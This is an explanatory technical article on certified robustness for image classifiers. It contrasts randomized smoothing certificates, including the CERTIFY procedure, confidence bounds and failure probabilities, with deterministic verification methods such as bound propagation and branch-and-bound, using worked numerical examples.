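# What randomized smoothing certificates certify, compared with deterministic verification

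## Proof and sampling as two ways to certify a prediction

A robustness certificate guarantees that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, gives the same answer for every input close enough to a given one. There are two main ways to produce such certificates for neural networks. Deterministic verification proves, without random sampling, that a network's prediction is the same for every input in a set. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier by averaging the network's answers over random noise added to the input, then uses samples to estimate how far the input can move without changing the new classifier's prediction. Published comparisons often put both kinds of result in one graph or table, although the guarantees apply to different classifiers and can fail for different reasons.

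### Small changes to an image

Certificates are needed because of adversarial examples. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, define an adversarial example as an input x′ that lies within a small distance of an ordinary input x but receives a different class from the same model. In a well-known case, adding noise too faint for a person to see makes a network classify a photograph as a gibbon when it had correctly recognized the original as a panda. The difference between the two inputs, δ = x′ − x, is the adversarial perturbation. Attack programs search for such perturbations, but a failed search proves little, because stronger attacks have broken many defenses that withstood earlier ones. A certificate rules out adversarial perturbations throughout a stated set, including any that no attack has tried.

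The usual set in work on smoothing is an l2 ball, which contains all inputs whose difference δ from x has an l2 norm below a radius r. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), is a list of 150,528 numbers, which researchers rescale from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1. On that scale, a radius of 0.5 allows a change of about 127 brightness levels to one number, 40 to each of ten numbers, 13 to each of 100, or 4 to each of 1,000. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives figures twice as large for a radius of 1.0. Spread evenly over the whole image, a radius of 0.5 allows a change of about a third of a level to each number. Much of the literature on deterministic verification instead uses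 the l∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number, so radii from the two literatures are not directly comparable.

A prediction is constant in the ball around x if the classifier returns the same class for x + δ for every δ of permitted size. The certified radius is a distance within which a certificate establishes this. The certificate concerns only stability. If a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate shows that it makes the same mistake throughout the ball, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that an image an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, and that a classifier that returns one class for every input is certifiable everywhere. The standard score, certified accuracy at radius r, is therefore the share of test inputs that the classifier gets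 right and that have a certified radius of at least r.

### Deterministic verification

A two-class linear classifier computes w·x + b, a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, and picks the class by the sign of the result. A perturbation δ changes the result by w·δ, whose absolute value is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, with equality when δ is parallel to w. So no perturbation shorter than |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ can change the class, but a slightly longer one can, which makes this distance the exact radius. For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1), then w·x + b = 5 and ‖w‖ = 5, so the radius is 1. The nearest point on the boundary between the classes is (1.4, 0.2).

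This calculation is both sound and complete, the two properties by which researchers judge a verification method. It is sound because it never certifies a ball that contains an input of another class, which would be a false positive. It is complete because it rejects a radius only when that radius exceeds the exact one, in which case the ball does contain such an input, so there are no false negatives. A method that is sound but incomplete sometimes fails to verify a prediction that is in fact stable.

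With several layers there is no such formula. A verifier must instead find the minimum margin over the ball, where the margin is the network's score for the predicted class minus its score for a rival class. If the minimum is positive for every rival, the prediction is constant throughout the ball. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that solving this problem exactly is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, a common type that passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. The running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers therefore accept that running time, settle for a lower bound on the margin, or require a specially designed network.

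Bound propagation computes a lower bound on the margin, which may be below the true minimum. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), and the margin is the first unit minus the second plus 0.4. The units always cancel, so the true margin is 0.4 everywhere. Interval bound propagation carries only a lowest and a highest value through each layer. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the lower bound is 0 − 1 + 0.4 = −0.6, and the method cannot certify the prediction even though it never changes. The bound is loose because the intervals don't capture the fact that the two units are always equal. Linear bound propagation captures part of this relationship by bounding each unit between two straight lines in x. Here ReLU(x) is at least x/2 and at most (x + 1)/2, so the margin is at least x/2 − (x + 1)/2 + 0.4 = −0.1, which is a tighter bound but still too low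 to certify the prediction.

Exact methods close the gap left by loose bounds. Some translate the network into logical constraints or a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and pass it to a general-purpose solver. The most successful tools use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. In the toy network, the split is at x = 0. Both units are zero when x is negative and equal x otherwise. The margin is exactly 0.4 in both branches, which completes the proof. In the worst case, though, the number of branches doubles with every unit that needs splitting.

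An annual competition tests how far deterministic verification reaches in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools again combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch-and-bound. One of the benchmarks grew out of an experiment on six image classifiers trained to be certifiable. In that experiment, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 verification tasks on small images under l∞ perturbations, and 2,994 of the tasks, about 5%, timed out. A seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 images in ten classes, had 6.58% timeouts and a certified accuracy of 66.04%, while a wider version had 14.33% timeouts and a certified accuracy of 60.28%. The wider network's lower certified accuracy may reflect less robustness or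 just more timeouts, and the certified accuracies alone cannot show which.

Even when a verification method is mathematically sound, a program that implements it can give wrong answers because of bugs or rounding. In the competition's main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 3,164 solved instances for α,β-CROWN and one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. They counted 94 such answers for NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and 955 for Agate, an unfinished entry.

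The remaining approach changes the network so that it is easy to verify. A Lipschitz bound L limits how fast a function's output can change as its input moves. If the input moves by a distance r, the list of class scores moves by at most L times r, so the gap between any two scores shrinks by at most √2 times L times r. Dividing the margin, which is the gap between the top two scores, by L√2 therefore gives a certified radius in the l2 norm. With L = 1 and top scores of 0.8 and 0.1, the radius is 0.7/1.414, or about 0.495, and computing it takes one run of the network.

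A small L is hard to establish because the constants of successive layers multiply. Ten layers with a constant of 3 each give a bound of 59,049, and the radius in the example drops below a hundred-thousandth. Brau and colleagues sort the remedies by where they impose the constraint. Some designers add a training penalty that pulls each layer's constant close to 1 but doesn't strictly enforce a limit. Others compute each layer's weights from free parameters, using a formula that guarantees a constant of at most 1. A third group uses a training algorithm that keeps the weights within that limit throughout. These remedies restrict the architecture. For example, the attention layers central to language models have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form.

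### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing leaves an ordinary network f, the base classifier, unchanged and certifies a smoothed classifier g built from it. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to give for x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The probability of that class is the top-class probability, p_A. If an attacker moves x a little, the old and new distributions of noisy inputs overlap heavily, so the class probabilities can change only slightly. Cohen and colleagues used this observation to prove that when p_A is above one half, g is constant in an l2 ball around x whose radius grows with p_A and σ. The noise is far larger than the perturbations it guards against. With σ = 0.25, a typical noise vector on an ImageNet photograph has a length of about 97, while the certified radius is perhaps 0.5.

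No one can compute g exactly when f is a large network. The probability of a class is the share of the noise distribution that falls in the region where f returns that class. A textbook formula gives this share for a linear classifier, because the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The regions of a deep network have intricate boundaries in thousands of dimensions, and there is no description of them that would let anyone calculate the share. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still calls these probabilities intractable expectations.

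A computer therefore runs a separate classifier, the sampled classifier. It draws a finite number of noisy copies of x, runs f on each and counts how often f predicts each class. If one class leads clearly enough, the sampled classifier returns that class. Otherwise it abstains, giving neither a prediction nor a certificate.

| Object | Answer for an input x | Can a computer evaluate it exactly? |
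|---|---|---|
| Base classifier f | The network's class for x itself | Yes, with one run of the network |
| Smoothed classifier g | The class f is most likely to give for x plus noise | Not for a large neural network |
| Sampled classifier | The leading class among a finite number of noisy copies, or an abstention | Yes, but the answer can vary from run to run |

The three can behave differently at the same point. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker who stays inside the certified ball cannot change g's prediction, but may find a point where the vote is nearly even and the sampled classifier will often abstain. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a faster substitute, gives a figure of over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 noisy copies each.

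Earlier defenses added noise and took a vote, but without guarantees. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues were the first to prove a guarantee for this approach, using inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of releasing statistics without exposing individuals. They used their method, PixelDP, to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet. Bai Li and colleagues (2018) then used tools from information theory to prove a larger radius. Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that the class probabilities alone can justify. For any perturbation beyond it, some base classifier with the same probabilities leads to a different prediction.

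### What a confidence bound promises

Estimating p_A is like estimating the bias of a coin. Each noisy copy is a toss, and it comes up heads when f returns the class in question. Suppose ten tosses all come up heads. The observed share is 100%, but the true probability p of heads may well be lower. A cautious lower bound is the value of p at which ten heads in ten tosses would have a probability of only 0.001. Solving p¹⁰ = 0.001 gives p = 0.501, which is just enough to conclude that the coin favors heads. This is a one-sided confidence bound, because a certificate needs only a lower limit on p. If one of the ten tosses had come up tails, the same reasoning, applied to the chance of nine or more heads, would give 0.376. That is too low to conclude that the coin favors heads, so a smoothing program would abstain. A bound computed this way from the number of successes in a fixed number of trials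 is called a Clopper-Pearson bound.

The figure of 0.001 is a probability over the tosses. Whatever the true p is, a person who follows the rule has at most one chance in 1,000 of announcing a lower bound above it. Once the tosses are over, the bound is either right or wrong, and the same is true of a probabilistic certificate once it is issued. The certificate's failure probability, α, is the upper limit on the chance, over the noise draws, that the procedure issues a false certificate for a given input. This guarantee is pointwise, meaning that it holds for each input separately, however awkward the input. A marginal guarantee is weaker because it limits only the average error over inputs drawn from some distribution.

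By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several certificates is false (the family-wise error rate) is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, even if the errors are not independent. If 100 certificates each have a failure probability of 0.001, the sum is 0.1, so all of them are true with probability at least 0.9.

### Which function, and proved or estimated

A deterministic verifier usually examines the network f itself. A typical smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g and does not guarantee anything about how f behaves at or near x. It also rests partly on an estimate, whereas a typical deterministic certificate rests on a proof about the particular input.

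The smoothing theorem involves no chance once the class probabilities are given. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes it as converting a separation between class probabilities into a deterministic guarantee over an l2 ball. The randomness in the certificate comes from estimating p_A, and it disappears when p_A can be calculated, as it can for the linear classifier above. With σ = 0.5, the share of the noise cloud on the correct side of the boundary is 0.977, and the theorem gives a radius of exactly 1, the same as the direct calculation. Cohen and colleagues proved that the two radii always match for two-class linear classifiers, and that f and g are then the same function, so the certificate needs no sampling and also holds for f.

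Certificates for a smoothed classifier can be deterministic. Li and colleagues describe a smoothing method for perturbations measured in the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. It uses a specially designed discrete noise distribution, and its certificates need no allowance for sampling error. In their benchmark, they evaluated deterministic and probabilistic methods separately, on the grounds that the two kinds of certificate have different meanings and apply to different models.

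## One image certified from 100,000 noisy copies

Suppose someone wants a certificate for a single photograph and chooses noise with σ = 0.5. They run the base classifier f on 100,000 noisy copies of the photograph, and f gives the same class for 99,000 of them. Cohen and colleagues' procedure turns this count into a certified radius of about 1.145 for the smoothed classifier g, with a failure probability of 0.001.

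### The smoothing theorem

Let A be the class that f is most likely to give for a noisy copy of x. Its probability is p_A, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up, the second most likely class. The theorem uses the function Φ(z), which is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The theorem is that g returns A for every x + δ with ‖δ‖ < R, where

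R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The theorem also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, though looser bounds make R smaller. A lower bound for p_A is enough by itself, because the runner-up's probability cannot exceed 1 − p_A. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula then simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This radius is the same as before with two classes and may be smaller with more, but it is still valid.

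The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can have any architecture and can even give random answers. It uses only how often f returns each class under noise, whereas a deterministic verifier has to analyze the network's layers.

The formula also has no term for the number of pixels. A radius of 1 is a smaller change per pixel in a larger image, but Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images also tolerate more noise. For example, suppose f first shrinks an image by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the user can double σ on the large image without changing the class probabilities, which doubles the certified radius.

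### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

With two classes, the proof comes down to finding the worst base classifier that fits the known value of p_A. Fix a perturbation δ, and let t be the distance of a noisy copy from x, measured along the direction of δ. For noisy copies of x, t has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For noisy copies of x + δ, it has mean ‖δ‖ and the same standard deviation. In every direction at right angles to δ, the two sets of noisy copies have the same distribution. Moving from x to x + δ therefore multiplies the probability density at each point by

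exp((‖δ‖t − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²),

a factor that depends only on t and rises with it.

Among all functions f that return A for a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, the worst case returns A for the smallest possible share at x + δ. It assigns A to the points that lose the most density when the center of the noise moves from x to x + δ. These are the points with the lowest t, added until their total probability at x reaches p_A. They form the half-space t ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The same reasoning underlies the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful test for telling two distributions apart.

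At x + δ, this worst-case classifier returns A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). The real f, whatever the shape of its regions, returns A at least that often. So g still returns A if this probability is above one half, which is true when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

In the example, σ = 0.5 and a cautious value for p_A is 0.989, so the flat boundary lies 1.145 from x. If an attacker moves the image by 0.5, the worst-case probability of A drops from 0.989 to about 0.90. It drops to 0.61 at a distance of 1.0 and to exactly one half at 1.145. At 1.3 it is 0.38, so the worst-case g no longer predicts A.

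With more than two classes, the opponent also assigns the runner-up a half-space on the far side, where the density increases most. The runner-up's probability can then rise as high as Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The general formula for R gives the distance at which A's falling probability equals the runner-up's rising probability.

### How tight the bound is

The half-space also shows why R is the largest radius that can be certified from the class probabilities alone. For any δ longer than R, the opponent can set the boundary perpendicular to δ, which keeps the probabilities at x the same but changes g's prediction at x + δ. Cohen and colleagues call their bound tight in this sense. The bound has to hold for every classifier consistent with those probabilities, so the particular network in use may be much more robust.

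The paper's extreme case has one dimension, two classes and σ = 1. The base classifier returns class −1 between about −0.67 and 0.67, and class 1 everywhere else. At x = 0, class 1 has a probability of 0.504, so the theorem certifies a radius of only 0.01. But noise centered at 0 lands in the middle interval more often than noise centered anywhere else, so moving away from 0 only makes class 1 more likely. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class 1 everywhere, and its true radius is infinite.

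For real networks, the evidence of how close the certified radius is to the exact one comes from attacks. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, searching beyond the certified radius R of each image. They found an adversarial example within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%. For about half of the images, the certified radius was therefore at least half of the exact one. For the rest, the exact radius may be much larger than 2R, or the attack may have missed adversarial examples within 2R.

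*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) attributes this kind of gap to the information that the certificate uses. Cohen's certificate uses the answers of f under a single noise distribution, while a "perfect" certificate would give the true worst case for the actual f. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) also use the smoothness of the network. The opponent's half-space switches abruptly from one class to the other, but a network's class scores change gradually. They used a Lipschitz bound for the base network near x to derive a larger radius for a smoothed classifier that averages such scores. On CIFAR-10, this brought the accuracy curve closer to the accuracy they measured under attack. However, they could only estimate the local Lipschitz constant by searching for steep places, and a search can miss the steepest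 one, so the larger radius helps explain the gap but is not a certificate.

### The procedure step by step

Cohen and colleagues call their procedure CERTIFY. In their experiments it has these steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as a guess at A.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the guessed class.
3. Compute a one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound for the probability of that class, with α = 0.001.
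4. Abstain if the bound is at most one half. Otherwise return the guessed class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound).

The first two steps use separate copies because choosing a class and measuring it on the same sample would bias the measurement. The class with the highest count is more likely than the others to have a count inflated by chance. With new copies, the guess is fixed before the counting starts, so the confidence bound applies to it.

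The first sample can be small because a wrong guess does not raise the failure probability above α, which is 0.001 here. If the guessed class has a true probability of one half or less, the lower bound exceeds one half with a probability of at most 0.001. When the bound does not exceed one half, CERTIFY abstains and issues no certificate.

In the example, 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree. The lower bound on p_A is the value of p at which the probability of 99,000 or more copies agreeing is 0.001, or about 0.98899. Since Φ⁻¹(0.98899) = 2.29, the radius is 0.5 × 2.29 = 1.145. If p_A were known to be 0.99, the radius would be 1.163, so allowing for sampling error reduces it by only 0.018. The bound exceeds one half only if at least about 50,490 copies agree.

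The procedure works because, with probability at least 1 − α, the lower bound is no higher than the true probability of the guessed class. When that holds and the bound is above one half, the theorem applies and the certificate is true.

With a sample this large, lowering α from 0.001 to 0.000001 reduces the radius in the example only slightly, from 1.145 to about 1.135. The computing time is a bigger drawback. On the graphics processor that Cohen and colleagues used, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet.

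### The ceiling on the radius

Even if every copy agrees, the bound on p_A stays below 1. The lowest probability that is still compatible with n agreeing copies out of n is α^(1/n), by the same calculation as for ten heads in ten tosses. The largest radius that CERTIFY can return is therefore σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), no matter how robust g is. With α = 0.001, the ceiling rises slowly with the number of copies:

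| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius | Largest radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

A base classifier that returns the same class for every input has an infinite true radius, but with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, its certified radius is 1.91. Certifying a radius of 4σ (2.0) would take about 218,000 copies, and 5σ (2.5) would take about 24 million.

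The ceiling explains why most published graphs of certified accuracy fall gradually and then drop to zero. In the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, the classifier with σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 29% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2.0. No image could have received a certificate as large as 2.0, so the zero does not show that all of the classifier's predictions can change within that distance. Using σ = 1.0 raises the ceiling to 3.81 and gives a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2.0, but accuracy without any attack falls from 57% to 44% because f has to classify much noisier images. Deterministic certificates have no ceiling of this kind. For example, the exact radius for a linear classifier keeps growing as the input moves away from the boundary.

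### Bounding every class separately

CERTIFY treats all classes other than A as a single class, so it certifies less than it could when their probability is spread over many classes. For example, if A has a probability of 0.45 and no other class has more than 0.05, CERTIFY will almost certainly abstain because p_A is below one half. The general formula, with σ = 0.5, gives a radius of 0.38.

The general formula requires a lower bound for p_A and an upper bound for p_B, but the runner-up class is not known in advance. Delattre and colleagues describe the standard solution, which is to compute a confidence interval for each of the c classes with a failure probability of α/c. By the union bound, the probability that all the intervals are correct is then at least 1 − α. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, each interval gets a failure probability of one in a million. In the example with 99,000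 agreeing copies, suppose no other class received more than 200 of the remaining 1,000. The separate bounds then give a radius of about 1.26 instead of 1.145, even though each bound has a smaller failure probability.

Dividing α by c loosens the bounds more when there are fewer copies. Delattre and colleagues therefore use the first small sample to sort the classes into groups. The leader and the runner-up each form a group, and the rest form another. If the rest together have more votes than the runner-up, the program moves the class with the most votes among the rest into its own group and checks again. On ImageNet this usually left three to five groups, so each bound got between a third and a fifth of α. In tests with 10,000 copies per image, CERTIFY's single bound did better than separate bounds for all classes at low noise levels and worse at high ones. Grouping came close to the better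 of the two in both cases.

Researchers dispute whether so many bounds are necessary. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, divides α into two parts, one for p_A and one for p_B, and uses the class with the second-highest count as the runner-up. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, this raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61. Delattre and colleagues argue that dividing by two is an error, and give a counterexample in which intervals computed with α/2 are all correct at once less often than they should be.

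However, if the program has guessed A from separate copies, as in CERTIFY, the certificate needs only two bounds to be correct: the lower bound for A and the upper bound for the true runner-up. α therefore needs to be split only two ways. The true runner-up is one particular class, even if nobody knows which. The class with the second-highest count has at least as many votes as the true runner-up, so its upper bound is at least as high. The objection does apply to a program that picks the leading class from the same sample it uses for the bounds, because it then needs a guarantee for whichever class comes out on top.

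Dividing the allowed failure probability in advance is still common. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026), for example, splits a total failure probability β equally among 3M Clopper-Pearson bounds, so each gets β/(3M).

### What the failure probability means

The smoothed classifier g is certified to return the same class for every image within an l2 distance of 1.145 of the photograph. For any given image, the certification procedure has a probability of at most 0.001 of issuing a false certificate.

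For that probability, the image, the network and σ are fixed, and only the 100,100 random noise vectors vary. So 0.001 is neither the share of images with false certificates nor an attacker's chance of success. How errors add up over a test set is a separate calculation. If the certificate is true, no perturbation within the radius changes g's prediction, however many an attacker tries. If it is false, at least one does, and an attacker who finds it can use it successfully every time. The 0.001 limit also holds for an image that an attacker picks without knowing the noise.

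The probability that a certificate is true, given that CERTIFY has issued it, can be very different from 99.9%. Voráček warns against assuming that it is 99.9%, because confidence intervals give no guarantee about an individual estimate once it has been computed.

The share of runs that issue a false certificate can be very different from the share of issued certificates that are false. One example is a two-class linear classifier with an input almost exactly on its boundary. Each class has a probability of almost exactly one half, and the true radius is almost zero. CERTIFY abstains in about 999 of every 1,000 runs. In the remaining run, an unusual draw pushes the lower bound above one half, and CERTIFY issues a certificate whose radius is almost always too large. Nearly every certificate issued for this input is therefore false, even though only one run in 1,000 issues a false certificate,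 which is within the guaranteed error rate.

If an input lies deep inside a region where f always returns the same class, every certificate issued for it is true. The probability that a particular certificate is true depends on how common each kind of input is, and CERTIFY makes no assumption about that.

The same example shows why a user must not rerun CERTIFY until it stops abstaining. For the input on the boundary, the user would eventually get a certificate, and it would almost certainly be false. As Voráček notes, a user who has drawn the planned number of copies has already used up the whole failure probability and cannot run another test. Methods that test the results several times have to divide α among the tests in advance.

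These distinctions are unnecessary for a sound deterministic verifier. It would return a radius of almost zero every time for the input on the boundary.

### Why false certificates should be rarer than α

One reason to expect a sampling failure rate below 0.001 is that Clopper-Pearson bounds are conservative. A count over n copies has only n + 1 possible values, so there are only n + 1 possible bounds, and the chance of error cannot equal α for every value of p. Voráček illustrates this with two coin tosses and α = 0.05. If the true probability of heads is 0.1, the lower bound is too high only when both tosses come up heads, which happens with probability 0.01 rather than 0.05. Randomizing the bound can remove this conservatism.

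The effect is strongest when p_A is very high. If p_A is above α^(1/n), which is 0.99993 in CERTIFY, even a perfect count gives a bound below p_A, so the bound can never be an overestimate. Conservative intervals make little difference when p_A is near 0.99, because the possible counts are so close together that the chance of an overestimate is between about 0.0009 and 0.001.

The slack in the theorem probably matters more. When the bound on p_A is too high in the example, the excess is typically about 0.0001, which adds less than 0.002 to the radius. The certificate is then false only if g changes its prediction within the slightly enlarged ball. For a two-class linear classifier it always does, because the theorem gives the exact radius. For a deep network, the attack results suggest that the nearest change of class is often much farther away, in which case a small overestimate does not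 make the certificate false.

Nobody can compute the exact radius of g for a large network, so the number of overestimates that lead to false certificates is unknown. The guaranteed bound on the probability of a false certificate therefore remains α = 0.001.

### A constant prediction can be wrong

The constant classifier of Cullen and colleagues shows that a certificate can be true even when the classifier is inaccurate. It ignores its input and returns one fixed class with a probability of 0.75. The smoothing theorem still applies because it allows random base classifiers. With σ = 0.5, CERTIFY would return a radius of about 0.33 for every image. All of these certificates would be true, but if the task had ten equally common classes, the classifier would be wrong 90% of the time.

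Deterministic verification has the same limit, so sampling is not the cause. If a network's last layer has all its weights set to zero and a constant that favors one class, its margin is the same for every input, and even interval bound propagation would find it exactly. A deterministic verifier would then prove, with no failure probability, that the prediction is constant at any radius. Certified accuracy corrects for this, but it requires the correct labels, which are available for a test set but usually not for an image that arrives in use.

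Cullen and colleagues point out that an image an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate. They conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether an attack has taken place, and that users can reliably act only on the absence of one. They also argue that calling such results guarantees may produce "more security theater than actual security". A team that relies on the word "guarantee" might leave out other protections, including protection against rotations and shifts of the image, which a certificate for small l2 changes is unlikely to cover.

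That last claim goes too far if there is a trustworthy limit on the attacker. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, and the received image has a true certificate with a radius of 1.145. The original image is then within 0.5 of the received one, so g gives both the same class. The certificate cannot show whether an attack took place, but it does show that no attack changed the prediction. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant when the attacker keeps to such a limit. But nothing in the received image shows whether the attacker did. An attacker who moves the image by 3 can reach a point well inside another class, where the image gets a large certificate of its own. A missing certificate is ambiguous too, because CERTIFY also abstains on ordinary images that are hard for f to classify under noise.

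They also argue that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows the certified radius can save effort by searching only outside the ball. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people who already have trusted access to the model. The argument applies equally to deterministic certificates, which give an attacker the same kind of information.

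## A smoothed classifier that disagrees with its base network

The certified radius of 1.145 in the last section applies to the smoothed classifier g. The base network f may return a different class for the same photograph, and a deterministic verifier could then certify f for that class. Both certificates would be true, because they describe different functions. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a single input number, simple enough to calculate exactly.

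### Opposite certificates for the same input

Suppose f returns class −1 for inputs between −0.397 and 0.397 and class +1 for all others, and the noise has σ = 1. This is the one-dimensional construction from the last section, with the middle interval narrowed so that the smoothing radius at x = 0 is 0.5.

An exact verifier examines f itself. At x = 0, f returns −1, and the nearest inputs of the other class are 0.397 away, so the verifier reports class −1 with a radius of 0.397. Smoothing instead classifies 0 by the labels f gives to noisy copies of it. 30.9% of these copies land in the middle interval, where f returns −1, and f returns +1 for the other 69.1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.691) = 0.5, the smoothing theorem certifies class +1 with a radius of 0.5. As in the earlier version, g returns +1 for every input.

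| Input | Class from f | Exact radius for f | Class from g | Smoothing radius for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.397 | +1 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | −1 | 0.097 | +1 | 0.54 |
| 1 | +1 | 0.603 | +1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | +1 | 1.603 | +1 | 1.68 |

At x = 1, f and g agree, but g's certificate does not hold for f. The smoothing radius of 0.87 extends down to x = 0.13, where f returns −1. A user who finds that f and g agree on an image therefore cannot assume that g's radius applies to f.

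A two-class linear classifier makes the same predictions as its smoothed version because more than half of the noise around x lands on x's side of a flat boundary. The two can disagree only if the boundary is not a single flat surface, as in this example, where it consists of the two ends of the interval.

Whether smoothing improves the prediction depends on the correct labels. If the base network is wrong on the middle interval, smoothing corrects the error. If −1 is the correct class there, g is wrong at x = 0 and certifies the wrong class. Smoothing preserves the −1 prediction at x = 0 only if more than half of the noise centered there falls inside the interval, which requires σ to be below about 0.59.

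Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) describe the same effect in image classifiers. As σ grows, the smoothed classifier assigns fewer inputs to classes that occupy small, enclosed regions and more to classes with large, open ones. Súkeník and colleagues cite measurements by Mohapatra and colleagues in which a smoothed classifier's accuracy on pictures of cats fell from 67% with σ = 0.12 to 22% with σ = 1. Its accuracy on ships was still 68% with σ = 1.

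### Noisy copies lie far from the photograph

In the one-dimensional example, many noisy copies fall close to x, but with images almost none do. For an ImageNet photograph with σ = 0.25, the noise vectors are typically about 97 long and vary in length by only about 0.2, so nearly all the copies lie in a thin shell far outside the certified ball.

So f's prediction for the photograph has practically no influence on g. If someone changed f to return a wrong class for every image within a distance of 90 of it, the class probabilities under noise would stay practically the same, and so would g's prediction and certified radius. For the same reason, a deterministic certificate for f gives no useful information about g unless its radius is around 97 or more.

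The distinction between the smoothed classifier and its base network f matters when someone tests a certificate by attacking it. Refuting a smoothing certificate with a radius of 0.5 requires an image within that distance for which f's most likely answer under noise is a different class. An image at a distance of 0.3 that changes f's answer without noise is not enough. Cohen and colleagues searched for refuting images by drawing several noise vectors at each step and moving the image in the direction that increased the average classification error. Confirming that an image refutes the certificate also requires sampling.

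The difference also matters in deployment, where a developer might certify a model by smoothing and then run f only once on each incoming image, because one run takes much less compute than a vote over many noisy copies. The certificates would still be true of the smoothed classifier, but they would not apply to f, the classifier in use.

### Networks that have never seen noise

The smoothing theorem also covers a base classifier trained only on ordinary photographs. But Cohen and colleagues point out that noisy images hardly overlap with ordinary ones, so there is no reason to expect such a network to classify them correctly. Its certificates would be true, but g might be inaccurate or CERTIFY might abstain on most images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compares networks trained with and without noise on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and reports that certified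 accuracy drops sharply without noise training.

The usual remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the training images. Cohen and colleagues fixed the smoothing noise at σ = 0.5 and varied the training noise. Any mismatch lowered certified accuracy, and too little training noise seemed to lower it more than too much. People who use smoothing therefore usually train a new network for it, which takes extra computation and can lower accuracy on ordinary images.

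The Laplace-bridged method tries to avoid this training. It runs the network once, approximates how the class scores would vary under noise, and draws its samples from the approximation. The Clopper-Pearson bound covers the error from sampling the approximation, but not the difference between the approximation and the real network. The paper offers a theoretical justification for its certificates, but the approximation treats the network as linear near x. The paper justifies this for small noise vectors, whereas a typical noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14 when σ = 0.25. Unless a separate argument bounds the approximation error, the confidence level does not apply to g itself.

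### Running the smoothed classifier

A user who wants g's prediction for an image, without a radius, can use a cheaper procedure than CERTIFY. Cohen and colleagues call it PREDICT:

1. Run f on n noisy copies of the image and count the votes for each class.
2. Take the two classes with the most votes and ignore the others.
3. Calculate how likely a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be if the two classes were equally probable.
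4. Return the leading class if that probability is at most α. Otherwise abstain.

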